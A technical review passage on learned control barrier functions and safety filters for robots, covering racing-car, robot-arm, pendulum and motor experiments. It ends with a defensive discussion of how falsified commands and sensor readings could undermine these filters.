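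Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a racing car with eight state variables, including its speed, sideslip, steering angle and wheel torque. The car has to stay within 3 m of the centre of an oval track. They compared CBVFs trained on states near these trajectories with CBVFs trained on states spread evenly along the edge of the constraint set. For a small network with little training, the new sampling cut the failure rate from 66% to 30%. For a larger network with the same amount of training, the rate fell only from 50% to 45%. Longer training brought the failure rate down to 8% and shrank the advantage further.

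The learned safe sets also overlapped more with a reference set. In one comparison, the overlap score was 0.70 instead of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The reference set came from another DeepReach network, larger and trained for longer, because the true set could not be computed on a grid. The comparison would therefore not reveal an error common to all the networks.

The filter then ran on a real car on a closed course, taking about 3 milliseconds per command, while a driver tried to race around the oval. It changed the steering by up to 0.6 rad and cut the torque before the turns, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and the car stayed on the track. In one turn the driver steered too little, and a simulation of the same turn without the filter ended outside the track. This is good evidence that a learned CBVF can work on a machine too complex for a grid, but there is no proof that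 the car stays safe when it starts from any state the network accepts.

### Learning only the correction for the dynamics

Derajić builds one safety property into the network itself. Since V is never greater than ℓ, he writes it as

V = ℓ − r, with r ≥ 0

and trains the network to produce only r, using an output that cannot be negative. The learned safe set then excludes every obstacle in ℓ, however badly the network approximates r.

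For the car approaching the wall, r is the stopping distance. Suppose that at a speed of 20 m/s the network outputs 20 m, when the correct value is 28.6 m. It still classifies every position inside the wall as unsafe, but it classifies distances between 20 and 28.6 m as safe, even though a crash is inevitable from there.

Four of the dissertation's five methods train on HJ solutions computed on a grid, so they are still limited to simple robot models, but they do not need a new computation when the surroundings change. For stationary obstacles, one network takes the robot's latest observation and outputs the weights of a second, much smaller network, which the controller can query many times before the next observation arrives. For moving obstacles, another method learns a barrier for the robot and a single obstacle in relative coordinates, and reuses it for every nearby obstacle. The program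 merges these barriers into one, although avoiding two obstacles may require opposite commands.

Derajić found that the methods avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives, both in simulation and on real ground and aerial robots. The advantage was greatest when obstacles moved or the controller planned only a short way ahead.

The fifth method, VertexCBF, avoids the grid during training as well, and handles systems with up to 13 state variables. It can't rely on the HJ equation alone, because over an infinite horizon the equation also has useless solutions. If ℓ is never below −10 in the region of interest, the constant function V = −10 satisfies the equation everywhere, because its gradient is zero and so its rate of change is zero. Yet this function labels every state unsafe. Derajić found that training often produced solutions like this.

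To prevent that, VertexCBF first estimates the right value at scattered states. The rate ∇V·(f + gu) is linear in u, so if each input has its own limits, some combination of extreme inputs gives the highest rate. A quadrotor's four rotors have 16 such combinations. From each chosen state, VertexCBF simulates sequences of these combinations and searches for the one with the largest worst-case margin. Trying every sequence of 20 steps would take 16²⁰ simulations, about as many as the values in the 12-variable grid. But if it keeps only the 1,000 most promising sequences after each step, it simulates about 320,000 steps per state.

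The search gives too low an estimate if it discards the best sequence, and too high an estimate if it stops before an unavoidable crash. Derajić tests the finished barriers in simulated runs because there is no bound on their error.

### Barriers learned from camera images

All these methods need equations of motion and a formula for the constraint. Neither is available for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, learn both from camera images.

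One network compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as showing a spill or not, and a second network learns a margin ℓ from these labels. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, then estimates Q(z, a), the worst future margin if the robot takes action a in latent state z and then acts as safely as possible. The latent state can have 512 or more numbers, so a grid with 100 points for each would need at least 10¹⁰²⁴ values.

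Earlier filters of this kind only switched to a safe action at the last moment. A CBF filter could intervene gradually, but Nakamura and colleagues found two problems with using existing value functions in one. First, the margin ℓ comes from a classifier that gives nearly the same high score to everything that has not yet failed, so all actions look equally safe until it is almost too late. They add a penalty on the slope of ℓ between safe and failed examples, which makes the margin fall gradually. Second, the training data come from a controller that tries only to be safe, so Q is unreliable for the actions a task controller would propose. They therefore take half of the training data from runs of a task controller.

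At each step, the filter accepts an action if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where a_safe is the safest known action, α is now a fixed fraction such as 0.85, and ε is a small allowance for error. This is a discrete-time CBF condition. It isn't linear in a, so there is no QP to solve. The program tests thousands of candidate actions and chooses the acceptable one closest to the proposal, which takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 candidates.

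Nakamura and colleagues ran 60 trials with each filter on a real arm, whose task controller had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in the trials that would otherwise have ended in a spill, so the success rate stayed at 38%. The latent CBF also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. There is no formal guarantee, because the state, the dynamics and the value function are all learned.

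### Barriers from sets that are already known

For linear machines with convex limits, engineers can often compute a large safe set without a grid. A filter that only checks whether the next state is in the set, however, intervenes abruptly at its edge. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn such a set Ω into a barrier. They define σ(x) as the smallest scale at which a copy of Ω still contains x, and set

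h(x) = 1 − σ(x)

If Ω is the interval from −10 to 10 and x is 7, a copy of Ω at 70% of full size just reaches x, so h is 0.3. The filter lets h fall by at most a fraction s per step. With s = 0.3, h must be at least 0.21 at the next step, so x can rise to 7.9. With s = 1, x may reach the edge of Ω in one step.

This h is always a valid CBF. If x is on the edge of the 70% copy, then x = 0.7z for some z on the edge of Ω, and some allowed command u keeps z inside Ω at the next step. Because the machine is linear, the command 0.7u takes x to 0.7 times the state that z reaches under u. The result is inside the 70% copy, so h does not fall. The command 0.7u is also allowed, because the set of allowed commands is convex and contains zero. Ω can have corners, because the discrete-time condition compares values of h and does not use its gradient.

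Wabersich and colleagues simulated a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables. They computed a safe set in about one second by using a type of symmetrical polytope that requires little computation. An older method, which computes the largest safe set exactly, had not finished after 24 hours. The filter took 3.4 milliseconds per step on average. They also chose the set to leave some control authority in reserve, which let the filter return the pendulums to the set when they started slightly outside it.

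In the hardware test, Wabersich and colleagues used an electric motor whose controller issues a command every 150 microseconds. They solved the QP in advance, which gave a separate formula for each of 127 regions, and the slowest evaluation took 28.04 microseconds. The test is better evidence of speed than of scale, because the model has only two state variables, both currents.

When even this is too slow, a neural network can approximate h, but the machine is then guaranteed only to end up near Ω, and how near depends on the network's error. In a steering simulation with six state variables, the network saved little time, taking 5.47 milliseconds per step compared with 5.95 for the exact filter.

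### When the variables left out of the barrier diverge

A barrier is easier to build if it omits some state variables. Tonkens and Herbert, for example, left out horizontal position and speed when they refined a quadrotor's barrier. But *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can enforce its constraint perfectly while a variable outside the barrier grows without limit.

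Their simplest example has three state variables:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u, x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

The constraint is x₁ ≥ 0. As with the car's distance to the wall, the input affects x₁ only through its speed x₂, so the filter uses a second-order version of the CBF condition, u ≥ −5x₂ − 6x₁. If x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ are non-negative at the start, the filter keeps them non-negative.

With a = −1, x₃ decays when left alone, and the filtered system settles at its target. With a = 1, x₃ grows when left alone. The unfiltered controller can still stabilise it by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative when x₃ is too high. The filter prevents this because it keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is also nonnegative. Therefore x₃' ≥ x₃, and if x₃ starts at 0.01, it is at least 220 after ten seconds.

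A less cautious filter would not solve the problem. Integrating the equation for x₃ shows that any controller that keeps x₁ non-negative leaves

x₃(t) ≥ e^t(x₃(0) − x₁(0))

If x₃ starts above x₁, x₃ diverges under every such controller. HJ reachability with the same constraint would also count these states as safe, because the constraint does not involve x₃. A designer who wants to keep x₃ bounded has to limit it in the constraint set, and then the barrier or the grid has to include it.

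In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, the filter likewise keeps the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart drifts away. Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which all the variables can stay bounded. For a linear system with one input, the variables outside the barrier must be stable on their own. A nonlinear system may satisfy the conditions and still drift under an ordinary filter. With air drag on the cart, a specially designed controller stopped the drift when the barrier's rate parameter was 10, but not when it was 2.

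If a second actuator adds an input u₂ to x₃', the filter can choose u₂ so that x₃ decays, even with a = 1. In the cart simulation, the second input was a torque between the cart and the pole, and an extra constraint on the cart's motion stopped the drift. However, Choi and colleagues assume unlimited inputs, and an attacker who took over u₂ could make x₃ diverge again. An alarm like Garg and colleagues' would not detect this, because it monitors only h.

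### False commands and false readings

The racing driver and the robot arm's task controller both proposed unsafe commands, and the learned filters corrected them on real hardware. The tests are also relevant to attacks that alter commands before they reach the filter, but neither the driver nor the task controller was looking for the filter's weak points. An attacker who knows the network could steer the machine towards states where it overestimates safety. An average failure rate of 8% is then a poor measure of the risk, because the attacker can aim for the cases where the filter fails.

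Neither experiment falsified a sensor reading or altered a command after it left the filter, and neither did the tests by Mestres, Wabersich and Choi and their colleagues. Derajić treats perception and state estimation as separate problems and leaves disturbances out of VertexCBF.

Adding a hijacked actuator to VertexCBF would take more than a larger search. The program can safely discard some of the controller's options, since this only makes it underestimate safety. But if it discards some of the attacker's options, it may miss the most damaging one and overestimate safety.

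False readings would affect each learned filter differently. The racing car gets its position from a satellite receiver combined with an inertial unit. An attacker who shifted the position reading by 1 m could let the car go 1 m past the edge of the track while the filter still treated it as inside. In the bag experiment, the filter and the task controller use the same camera images, so one altered image could cause errors in both. Derajić's construction excludes only obstacles that appear in ℓ, and an attacker who hides an obstacle from the sensors also removes it from ℓ.

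Some related work does address false inputs. The filter in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* combines a learned barrier with a constraint for each fault pattern. GUARDIAN kept a simulated aircraft on the runway despite altered camera images.

The set-based barrier may be the easiest to protect with an error bound. Its designer already checks that Ω contains a ball of some radius r around the origin, so h changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. An estimation error of at most M therefore requires a margin of M/r. With r = 2 and M = 0.5, the designer subtracts 0.25 from h. Stafström and colleagues' bound could supply M for the electric motor, where resistance makes errors in the currents die out, but not for the inverted pendulums, which are unstable.
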